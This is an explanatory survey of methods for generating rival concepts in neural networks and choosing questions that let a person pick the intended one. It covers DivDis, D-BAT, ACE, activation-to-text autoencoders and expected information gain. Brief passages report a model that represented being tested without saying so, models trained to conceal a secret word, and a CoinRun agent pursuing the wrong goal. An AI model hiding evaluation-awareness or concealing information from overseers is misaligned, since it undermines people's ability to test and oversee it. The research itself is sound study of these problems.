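*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a two-stage method called DivDis, which finds several rules that fit the labels and then uses a few extra labels to choose one. In the paper's running example, the labeled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit perfectly, and labeling a single picture of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between them.

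They begin with the set of near-optimal functions. Let L(f) be the average error of a function f on data like the training data. The set is

F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }

for some small ε. More data of the same kind can't separate the members of this set, because they nearly always agree on it. The set is also far too large to search. Lee and colleagues shrink it with a collection of unlabeled pictures that includes the new combinations, such as cows on sand, and treat two functions as the same if they give the same answer to every picture in the collection.

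The network has a shared body, which extracts features from a picture, and several "heads", each of which turns those features into its own prediction. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

- the errors of every head on the labeled pictures;
- λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabeled pictures;
- λ₂ times a penalty on heads whose predictions on the unlabeled pictures are too lopsided.

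Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one head's prediction from another's. Suppose the unlabeled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, knowing one prediction doesn't help you guess the other, so the mutual information is zero. If both classify by the background, it is one bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no prediction.

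Penalizing the mutual information between two heads' predictions discourages them from using the same feature, even if they give opposite answers. Simply rewarding disagreement would not, because two heads could both use the background and disagree on every unlabeled picture. Their mutual information would still be one bit, since each prediction determines the other. A head that labels every unlabeled picture a cow would avoid this penalty, because a constant prediction has no mutual information with anything. The lopsidedness penalty is meant to prevent this.

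In the second stage, the program ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, requests labels for the top-ranked pictures, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, but one label was enough for the digit-and-photograph pictures. They also tried choosing a head without any new labels. A heat map of one training picture showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so a person who knew which half mattered could pick the head.

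In these experiments, the program looked up the labels for the requested pictures in the dataset instead of asking a person. A stored label is always available and is never "I can't tell", so the experiments measure how well the method finds and separates candidates, but leave out most of the difficulty of asking people.

The hardest test used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Lee and colleagues kept only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land in the training set. They reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because a classifier that uses only the background can do well on average and still get nearly every waterbird on land wrong. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks and 36.0 per cent for that ensemble when it could request labels in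 the same way as DivDis.

The ensemble's small gain shows that querying achieves little without the right candidates. If both networks have learned to recognise water, the labels can only help choose the better water detector. Good candidates also greatly reduced the number of labels needed. With 4 labels from the new data, DivDis beat two methods that retrained a network with 128 labels, one of which adjusted only the final layer.

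DivDis has a smaller advantage when the training data contain some exceptions. On the ordinary version of a dataset of celebrity faces, in which hair colour goes with gender for most people but not all, DivDis reached 55.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group. A method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers tuned its settings using group labels, but only 40.6 per cent without them.

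### How often should the candidates disagree?

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT. It trains one model in the usual way, then trains another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the finished model on unlabeled data. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each of the labels 0 and 1, the penalty on an unlabeled picture is

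−log( p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) )

The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree, so the penalty is zero only when that probability is 1. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after the other because they found that training both together was unstable.

In the coloured-digit training set, each digit had its own colour. An ordinary network scored 12.3 per cent once the colours were random, barely better than guessing, while the better of the two D-BAT models scored 90.2 per cent. On the digit-and-photograph pictures, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent, but only to 58.0 per cent when the unlabeled photographs showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that unlabeled data can also create a new shortcut. If the unlabeled pictures look different enough from the training pictures, the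 new model can make the same predictions as the old one on anything that looks like training data and different predictions on everything else, without learning any new feature of the objects.

DivDis and D-BAT each rely on an assumption about how often the intended concept and its rival disagree. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested this by changing how often zeros appeared with cars in the unlabeled pictures. D-BAT worked best when the digit and the photograph indicated different labels in every picture, and DivDis worked best when they indicated different labels in half of the pictures. At other rates of disagreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

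Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define the mix rate as the share of unlabeled examples on which at least two of the concepts disagree. Suppose half of the pictures show waterbirds, half have water in the background, and bird and background conflict in 10 per cent of all the pictures. A head that recognises birds perfectly and another that recognises backgrounds perfectly will agree on the other 90 per cent, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. DivDis penalises the correct pair of heads for this mutual information, and may select a distorted pair that disagrees more often. D-BAT penalises the correct pair even more heavily, because its objective favours disagreement on every picture.

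ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. It starts with heads that fit the labels and differ slightly by chance, then widens those differences. If head A gives a picture a 70 per cent chance of being a waterbird and head B gives it 40 per cent, the probability that A answers "waterbird" and B answers "landbird" is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. ACE ranks the unlabeled pictures by this probability and trains A towards "waterbird" and B towards "landbird" on the highest-ranked ones. It then does the same for the opposite split. With 1,000 unlabeled pictures and a bound of 10 per cent, it would train the heads to disagree on only 50 pictures in each direction. On datasets where one kind of conflict is much more common than the other, such as Waterbirds, ACE pools the two directions and would instead take the top 100 pictures overall.

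Daniels and colleagues call this selective and confident disagreement. It is selective because the heads may agree on most pictures, and confident because ACE trains each head towards a definite yes or no. This training pushes the boundary between the two answers away from regions with many pictures, where the boundary of a head that blended bird and background would tend to lie. This helps only if human concepts have their boundaries in regions with few pictures, an assumption that Daniels and colleagues connect to Wentworth's work on natural abstractions.

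They compared the methods on six sets of images, text and artificial points, with mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent. DivDis did best at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100, as expected. ACE beat both when its bound was correct and fairly close to the true rate. ACE did poorly when its bound was set at 50 per cent but the concepts disagreed less often.

Daniels and colleagues also ran all three methods on the original Waterbirds, whose training set contains some waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so these scores are not comparable with the 82.4 per cent above. The networks received labels only for the birds. The scores measure how well one head learned the bird and the other learned the background.

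| Method | Bird accuracy (%) | Background accuracy (%) | Worst group, bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |

ACE and DivDis recognise birds about equally well, and the difference between their worst-group scores is well within run-to-run variation. ACE's advantage is in recognising backgrounds, a concept for which it had no labels. This matters for asking questions because a muddled rival concept will differ from the intended one on the wrong pictures. However, Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels, not questions, to decide which head stood for which concept.

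They acknowledge two main limitations. First, the results depend on the lower bound, which they choose in a somewhat ad hoc way. They try many values and take the highest that doesn't noticeably worsen the fit, using a threshold they set with knowledge of the right answers. Second, the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the labels. The experiments used only two heads and yes-or-no labels, though the method extends to more heads. The experiments also included an early trial on detecting tampered measurements.

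### Showing a person two winning screens

Different reward functions can also fit the same examples. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents ran past it to the end of the level, having apparently learned "move right" instead of "get the coin". The failure became rarer as the researchers randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels.

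Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used an early, proprietary version of ACE to find both goals. They first trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. On 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place, it got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. This was only slightly better than a program that moved or jumped to the right at random, which got 55.50 per cent because many coins lie on the way.

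The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and saved the screen images from the start of each. From these images and its rewarded experience, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. The agent could then show a person two images, each scoring high under one candidate, and ask which showed the real success. Once the coin reward was chosen, the agent trained on the new levels using its own estimate of that reward, and its score rose to 71.70 per cent. In one level, it went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

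Anyone who knows the game could answer this question without understanding reward functions or even knowing that the agent had two of them. But Armstrong and colleagues describe asking only as something the agent could do. Even when the agent knew the goal, it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. An agent that received no answer and pursued the average of the two goals scored 65.42 per cent.

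### Why more candidates may not help

Benoit and colleagues found that training more heads to cover the many possible rules didn't work. They tested DivDis and D-BAT with different network designs and kinds of pretraining, the general training a network gets before the task. The best combination beat the next best by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no single network was best on both of their datasets. Performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was a poor predictor of which would work.

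Benoit and colleagues then took the second-best network for each method and gave it more heads or models. On the version of Waterbirds with no exceptions, D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1 per cent with either two or five models. DivDis fell from 49.4 per cent with two heads to 48.4 with five, and its performance declined in a further test with as many as 64 heads. They had assumed that someone would always pick the best candidate, so poor choices at the asking stage can't explain these results.

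A small example shows why diversity alone guarantees so little. Suppose there are four unlabeled pictures and all of them show cows, so the correct answers are 1111. There are sixteen possible sets of answers, and a method could return these seven:

0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110

Any two of the seven candidates disagree on at least half of the pictures, yet none gets more than two pictures right. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, for n unlabeled examples whose labels are yes or no, there can be 2n − 1 candidates such that every pair disagrees on at least half of the examples and no candidate is right on more than half. Requiring candidates to disagree does not rule this out. When these methods succeed with only two candidates, the network must already have tended to learn features that people care about.

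The right inclination also depends on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT with a fixed training set and constructed two unlabeled collections. With the first, a plain network scored 89.2 per cent and a ResNet, a popular design for image recognition, scored 56.7. With the second, the plain network scored 55.4 and the ResNet 77.0. So a network that finds the right rivals with one unlabeled collection may not find them with another.

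ACE partly answers the criticism about unlabeled data, since it can work across a range of mix rates, but it still depends on the network. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, had more success with large numbers of heads on a different problem. They attached 100 heads to a reward model, which scores an AI's replies according to what people prefer. The heads differed because each had a different fixed random function added to its output, with no explicit penalty for agreeing. A few labeled comparisons from a particular user or task then set each head's weight, which is proportional to e^(−number of mistakes). A head with no mistakes therefore counts about seven times as much as a head with two.

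Reweighting the heads raised the accuracy of a small reward model on a standard benchmark from 88.4 to 89.7 per cent after ten examples from each group of tasks. The best possible weights would have given 93.1 per cent. Most of the benefit of adding heads came between 5 and 25 heads. The method seems to help most when it is unclear what people prefer, because preference data can have several valid interpretations and different heads can learn different ones. On four datasets with other kinds of change, such as pictures from new places, reweighting was no better than weighting all heads equally.

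*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that generates candidates by training a network, identifying the most important directions in its weights, and blocking them in the next round so that the network has to learn something new. The procedure failed on larger image networks, although a related method improved substantially on earlier methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that when methods compare data from several environments, the right features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the misleading feature behaves the same way in every environment. A few varied environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

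### When the intended concept is missing

Asking humans questions can't identify the intended concept if it isn't among the candidates. Benoit and colleagues make this point about the second stage of DivDis, which can only choose from the candidates the first stage found. KWIK, the older scheme that passes disputed cases to a human, has the same weakness.

It can be hard to notice when neither head matches the person's concept. If two heads disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so every requested label counts in favour of one head. If the person's concept has nothing to do with either head, 16 labels might split nine to seven, and DivDis will return the head with nine. A designer could guard against this by requiring a nearly perfect score, since the chance that either of two irrelevant heads would get at least 15 of the 16 right is only about one in two thousand.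 This check doesn't work with a single label, because one of the heads always gets it right. The CoinRun question has the same problem unless the person can answer "neither".

A candidate may get every question right and still be the wrong concept. Suppose an AI looking for "tank" has two candidates, "cloudy" and "large vehicle", and the only pictures they disagree about are tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud. "Large vehicle" will get all of them right. A picture of a tractor under cloud would show that "large vehicle" is wrong, but both candidates predict "tank" there, so a program that asks only about disagreements will never ask about that picture. Lee and colleagues considered requesting labels for random pictures and noted that this wastes some labels on pictures where the candidates agree. But only those pictures can reveal a mistake the candidates share, so some random questions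 seem worthwhile whenever the list of candidates may be incomplete.

An AI may also lack the feature it needs to form the right candidate. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was uncertain. Another agent, trained with the coin in random places, stood in for the human and supplied the next move. Help improved the score, but the agent usually asked only after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better.

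To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should get help. The program given the raw screen asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably didn't represent the coin. The agent in Armstrong's experiment could find "get the coin" as a candidate because ACE worked from the screen images, which still showed the coin.

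## Putting an internal concept into a question a person can answer

The two CoinRun screens made a good question because both candidate goals concerned things a person could see. Many internal concepts are harder to show. When a neural network processes an input x, the activity in one of its layers is a list of thousands of numbers, h(x), called an activation. A simple internal concept might be a direction w in the space of such lists, with a threshold t, so that x counts as an instance when

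w · h(x) > t

People can't tell by looking at w whether it is what they mean by "diamond", but they can judge a stone, a picture of a stone, a sentence about stones, or which of three stones doesn't belong. The AI therefore has to turn w into a question of one of these kinds. If it does this badly, the person will answer a different question from the one the AI needed to ask, and a truthful answer may eliminate the right candidate.

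### Cases and comparisons

The simplest question presents one case and asks whether the word applies to it. The person can answer in a few seconds without knowing how the AI works, and the AI can compute from h(x) whether each candidate concept applies. But the answer covers only that case and doesn't reveal the person's reason. The person and the AI may also have different information. If the AI has a chemical analysis of a stone and the person has a photograph, "yes" may only mean that the stone sparkles like a diamond. Adding the analysis to the question helps if the person understands it.

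An AI can also make up a case for which two candidate concepts give different results, such as a photograph of a tank in sunshine. One answer then provides as much information as many would, with little extra effort from the person. But the made-up case may differ from ordinary ones in unintended ways. For example, a person may say "not a tank" because the shadows look wrong. The AI can guard against this by producing several versions and running each one through its own network to confirm that the two concepts give different results for it.

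Artificial cases can also change what happens inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations into text. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test problems and scenarios. On ten of the sets, the translations for more than 5 per cent of transcripts indicated that the model represented itself as being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything suggesting this. When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven test sets to be more realistic, the share of such transcripts fell or stayed the same in every set. An invented case may therefore activate a concept that real cases don't, and a candidate's result on the invented case may not hold for real ones.

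Odd-one-out questions avoid the disputed word. The person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. To predict the answer from a network, one finds the two pictures with the most similar activations and chooses the third. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Lukas Muttenthaler took an existing collection of millions of human odd-one-out judgments and trained a small add-on to a vision model to reproduce them. The team used the adapted model to generate similar judgments about a much larger set of images, then trained other models on those judgments. The resulting models agreed with people more often than ordinary vision models, which had tended to group pictures by superficial features such as background colour and texture, much as the network in the tank story did.

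A choice among three pictures can give up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, while a yes-or-no answer can give at most one. But the choice doesn't show which kind of similarity the person had in mind. Given a diamond ring, a loose diamond and a glass ring, one person will remove the loose diamond because the other two are rings, and another will remove the glass ring because the other two have diamonds. The DeepMind project also reshaped the models' representations to fit human judgments, so the resulting concept may not be one the model had before. This differs from finding out which of an AI's existing concepts a person means.

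### Translating activations into words

A description covers every case at once, so the AI learns more when a person confirms the chemical definition of "diamond" than when they classify any single stone. But someone or something has to write the description, and it may be wrong. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, break a network's activity into a combination of learned directions, which are labelled afterwards by inspecting what each one responds to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls labelling the longest stage of that process and the one where it becomes less reliable.

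The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produces its text directly. It consists of two language models, both started from copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation actually encodes, so nobody can mark the text right or wrong directly. Training therefore rewards text from which the reconstructor can produce an ĥ close to the original h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

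FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The tools built for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that false text can pass this test, because the test checks only that the text contains enough to regenerate the activation. In one case, the verbalizer was given an activation from a passage about Korean history and named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. That detail was wrong, but it would still help a reconstructor place the activation among those for Korean history.

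Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for evidence outside the reconstruction score. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot with the rhyme "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This kind of check is valuable for writing questions because it connects a word in the description to what the model does next.

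How often the descriptions are wrong depends on what counts as an error. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four released tools into separate claims and had another language model compare each claim with the source text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. When a passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description from one of the tools they had retrained gave three other names. Yet a judge that saw only the released tools' descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. The error rate probably overstates the problem somewhat, since a correct report of a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text had not yet mentioned a rabbit.

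Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more often true. They advise reading the output for its themes. This is sensible for someone auditing a model, but less useful for an AI that has to tell two candidates apart, because candidates that still fit after many examples will usually share a theme and differ in a detail.

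In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made descriptions of a model's activations substantially more accurate by rewarding verifiably true claims and penalizing verifiably false ones during a short final phase of training. When they used the reward and penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could usually identify a writer's native language or the period of a book better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the descriptions can reveal information that a model holds but doesn't report when asked.

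Their results on hypothetical behaviour were less encouraging. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the descriptions showed that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this task stopped improving after 100 rounds of training, and none of the new methods raised them meaningfully. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several tools of this kind were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Separating questions depend on similar predictions about unfamiliar cases.

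Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained tools to answer direct questions about an activation, such as whether it concerns carbon or sparkle. Simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered the scores by as much as 10 per cent, and the tools produced confident but made-up answers. A direct question gives such a tool material for a plausible guess, as a leading question does for a witness.

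In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was putting less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is that capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An AI that only uses these descriptions to draft questions can tolerate more error than a monitor can, as long as it checks each description against how the candidate concept classifies new cases before showing it to anyone.

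### Teaching a concept by example

When no existing word or short phrase fits, the AI can show the person examples until they have learned the internal concept, then ask whether it is what they meant. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test whether the person has learned the right concept. The machine's concept assigns a value to each pair of an input and an output. The person sees new pairs and predicts the value the machine would assign to each, and the test measures how often they are right. For instance, a model might teach someone that it rates flowery answers highly, and the person would then try to predict its ratings of answers they hadn't seen.

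Kim and colleagues use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which the model keeps track of what the user understands and takes the initiative in helping them understand the model better. They argue for this approach but report no experiment. They also concede that models often can't correctly explain their own behavior, that conversations are hard to replicate because the person's replies are part of the method, and that a deceptive model could leave out what matters most. They think inspecting the network directly may work better for high-stakes cases.

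Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a machine's concept without having a name for it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They checked that each concept was informative by teaching it to another AI agent, and that it was novel by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. Four top grandmasters then spent a fixed amount of time studying positions that illustrated the concepts, along with lines of play from AlphaZero's search. All four did better afterwards than in a baseline test.

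Some of that improvement could have come from practice, since the study had only four players and compared their scores with their own earlier ones. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may also have learned a different but similar concept that leads to the same move in the test positions. That difference matters little for improving at chess, but it would matter if the aim were to check whether the grandmaster's concept was identical to the AI's. The method also takes a lot of time from experts who are already close to understanding the concept.

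A new word can make an unfamiliar concept easier to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed adding words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the internal representations of those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. Kim and colleagues suggest words for concepts that humans lack, such as "machine good" for the model's concept of a good answer. People who hear "machine good" are less likely to assume it means what they mean by "good".

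A new word means nothing to a person until they learn it. If they learn it from examples, they face the same ambiguity that the AI did. Suppose an AI uses "dax" for one of its candidate concepts and shows someone twenty daxes that are all clear gemstones. The person may conclude that "dax" means any clear gemstone. If asked whether diamonds are daxes, they will answer about their own guess, which may differ from the AI's concept.

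### Repairing part of a concept

All these forms assume that one of the candidates is close to right. When none is, the person needs a way to say what is missing. Subramonyam and colleagues, who gave the example of the poster for a five-year-old, treat a concept in use as a structure with separable parts. These parts include attributes such as text density, their preferred values, how the attributes depend on each other, which combinations are allowed, and what takes priority. They then list moves that either party can make to change one part. A client can add an attribute, offer a counterexample, compare two font weights, or ask the designer to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a hallway.

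Subramonyam and colleagues apply this to an existing program that writes quiz questions from textbook passages. Some of its questions were poor because the AI couldn't tell what to focus on. In their proposed repair, the program would list what it treats as signs of importance, perhaps including how often the passage mentions something. The teacher would delete that sign, describe what a student should be able to do with the mechanism of energy transfer, and give more weight to cause and effect. Such an exchange can reveal an attribute that no candidate included, which yes-or-no answers might never do. But it takes several rounds, and the teacher has to put half-conscious standards into words. The researchers call their examples "analytic reinterpretations" and didn't test them on users. The displayed list may also not match the AI's internal concepts, so the AI would still have to check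 each revision against them.

### Two candidates with the same description

Suppose an AI has two candidates for "diamond". Candidate A covers crystals of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Candidate B covers stones that pass a jeweller's heat test. Moissanite, a gem made of silicon carbide, conducts heat well enough to pass many such tests, so only B includes it. Suppose also that one stone in 1,000 in the AI's experience is moissanite and the candidates agree on all the others. A tool that describes activations might well produce "hard, clear gemstone used in jewellery" for both.

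The tool has little reason to do better. It describes one activation at a time, and on an ordinary diamond both candidates are active together. Lek and colleagues also found a blind spot in the reconstruction reward. If all activations have length 1, the lowest squared error the reconstructor can expect after reading a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit z. Suppose four activations are equally likely and point up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the expected error is 2. Adding the word "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right still average zero, so the error is still 2 and training gives no credit for the extra word. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, asks the reconstructor to remove noise from a partly scrambled activation, a task in which ruling out possibilities does help. It kept most of the gain in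 usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

They also measured how well descriptions distinguish nearly identical sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge has to say who lent the book, using a description of either the right sentence or the other one. If both descriptions only mention that someone lent a book, the judge does equally well with either. After a few hundred training steps, the right description typically made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the other description did. That is encouraging, but the difference between these sentences is visible in their text, while candidates A and B differ only on an input that the AI may not have examined.

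Once the AI has found a moissanite, it could try to describe how the moissanite's activation differs from a diamond's. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested something similar on models trained to conceal a secret word. Describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. The paper also tested word analogies, which involve adding and subtracting activations, and the descriptions mostly named the target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A description of "moissanite minus diamond" might therefore mention silicon but not carbon, so the AI should probably describe "diamond minus moissanite" too.

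The forms of question do very differently on this example:

| Form | Question | Answer if the person means A | Answer if the person means B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case drawn at random | Is this stone a diamond? | Same as for B, except on one stone in 1,000 | Same as for A, except on one stone in 1,000 |
| Description | Do you mean a hard, clear gemstone used in jewellery? | Yes | Yes |
| New word | Is "dax", which you learned from 20 ordinary diamonds, your word "diamond"? | Probably yes | Probably yes |
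| Odd one out | Which doesn't belong: a diamond, a moissanite or a cubic zirconia (an imitation that fails the heat test)? | The diamond | The cubic zirconia |
| Generated case | This stone is silicon carbide but passes the heat test. Is it a diamond? | No | Yes |

With random cases, the AI would have to show about 3,000 stones to have a 95 per cent chance of including a moissanite. The odd-one-out question separates the candidates if the person is thinking about what makes something a diamond, but someone who sorts stones by price would also remove the diamond. The generated case is the best of the five. The AI doesn't have to describe its candidates, only find an input on which they disagree. However, the wording puts the chemistry first, which may influence the answer.

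Kim and colleagues' prediction test needs the same care in choosing stones. Someone who learned B when the AI was teaching A has about a 98 per cent chance of correctly predicting whether A applies to every one of 20 randomly chosen stones. If ten of the 20 are moissanites, the same person will get those ten wrong.

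## Choosing the question that separates the rivals

The moissanite question worked because the AI had only two candidates and had already found a stone they disagreed about. With several candidates and many possible stones, the AI also has to decide what to ask first. It can choose a question the way a scientist chooses an experiment. Each candidate predicts an answer to each question, and a good question rules out many candidates whichever way the person answers.

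### Halving the candidates

If all the candidates are equally likely and people always answer correctly, the best yes-or-no question is one for which half the candidates predict "yes", because either answer eliminates half of them. In the earlier example of an AI that distinguishes 30 kinds of object, 1,024 possible meanings of "diamond" were left after 20 answers. Ten more questions, one for each remaining kind, would reduce those to one. If the AI instead described one complete meaning at a time and asked whether it was right, it might need 1,023 questions. With only two candidates, as DivDis normally has, any question that separates them eliminates one.

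Questions with more than two possible answers can rule out candidates faster. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that searches for an item in a list. Four programs fit the request. One returns true or false, and another returns every position where the item occurs. The other two return only the first position, but if the item is missing, one returns nothing and the other stops with an error. The AI could ask what should happen when the program looks for 7 in the list 5, 7, 7. The last two programs give the same result here, so the answer yields 1.5 bits. If the AI instead asks about looking for 9 in the list 5, 7, all four programs behave differently, so the answer yields 2 bits and identifies the program the user wants.

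A question with n equally likely answers yields log₂ n bits. The AI could get the most bits by listing all its candidates and asking the person to choose, but then the person would have to examine every one. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with a few possible answers that divide the candidates evenly.

### Expected information gain

Candidates are rarely equally likely, and people sometimes give wrong answers. A more general measure comes from Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who built on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon measured the uncertainty of something with several possible outcomes as

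H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the outcomes and p is the probability of each. The uncertainty is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The expected information gain of a question q is then

EIG(q) = H(answer to q) − Σ P(c) × H(answer to q, given c)

The first term is how uncertain the AI is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it already knew which candidate c was the right one. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) shows that the difference equals how much the answer will reduce the AI's uncertainty about the candidates, on average. Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to make a decision, so it ignores the answer's practical value.

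Suppose an AI has four candidates for "diamond", with these probabilities:

- A, a carbon lattice of any origin (0.4);
- B, a carbon lattice that formed underground (0.3);
- C, any clear, cut, sparkling stone (0.2);
- D, any form of carbon (0.1).

It can ask whether each of four things is a diamond: a cut gem with a carbon lattice grown in a laboratory, a cut zirconia, a lump of graphite, or some dull grit with a carbon lattice that a factory made for grinding tools. If people always answer correctly, the second term of the formula is zero, because each candidate predicts a definite answer. Only the uncertainty of the answer remains. For the lab-grown gem, A, C and D predict "yes", so the probability of "yes" is 0.7 and the gain is

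−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

| Is this a diamond? | Candidates that predict "yes" | Probability of "yes" if answers are correct | Gain if answers are correct (bits) | Gain if 10% of answers are wrong (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull lab-grown grit | A, D | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Cut lab-grown gem | A, C, D | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Cut zirconia | C | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Graphite | D | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

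The grit comes first. We can check its gain by measuring the AI's uncertainty about the four candidates instead of the answers. Before the question, that uncertainty is 1.85 bits. "Yes" leaves A at 0.8 and D at 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. "No" leaves B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, which is 0.97 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so on average 0.85 bits remain and the question removes 1.00 bit.

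A second question then always identifies the matching concept. After "yes", the AI asks about graphite, which D covers and A doesn't. After "no", it asks about zirconia, which C covers and B doesn't. Starting with the cut gem would take an average of 2.2 questions. A "no" would establish B immediately, but a "yes" would leave three candidates, and half the time the AI would need a third question.

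If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, the answer about the grit is still equally likely to be yes or no, so the first term remains 1 bit. But the AI would now be uncertain of the answer even if it knew the right candidate, and subtracting this uncertainty of 0.47 bits leaves a gain of 0.53 bits. A "yes" no longer rules out any candidate. It multiplies the probabilities of A and D by 0.9 and those of B and C by 0.1. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 raises A from 0.4 to 0.72. If the person then says that graphite isn't a diamond, A rises to 0.86, so two questions are no longer enough to be sure.

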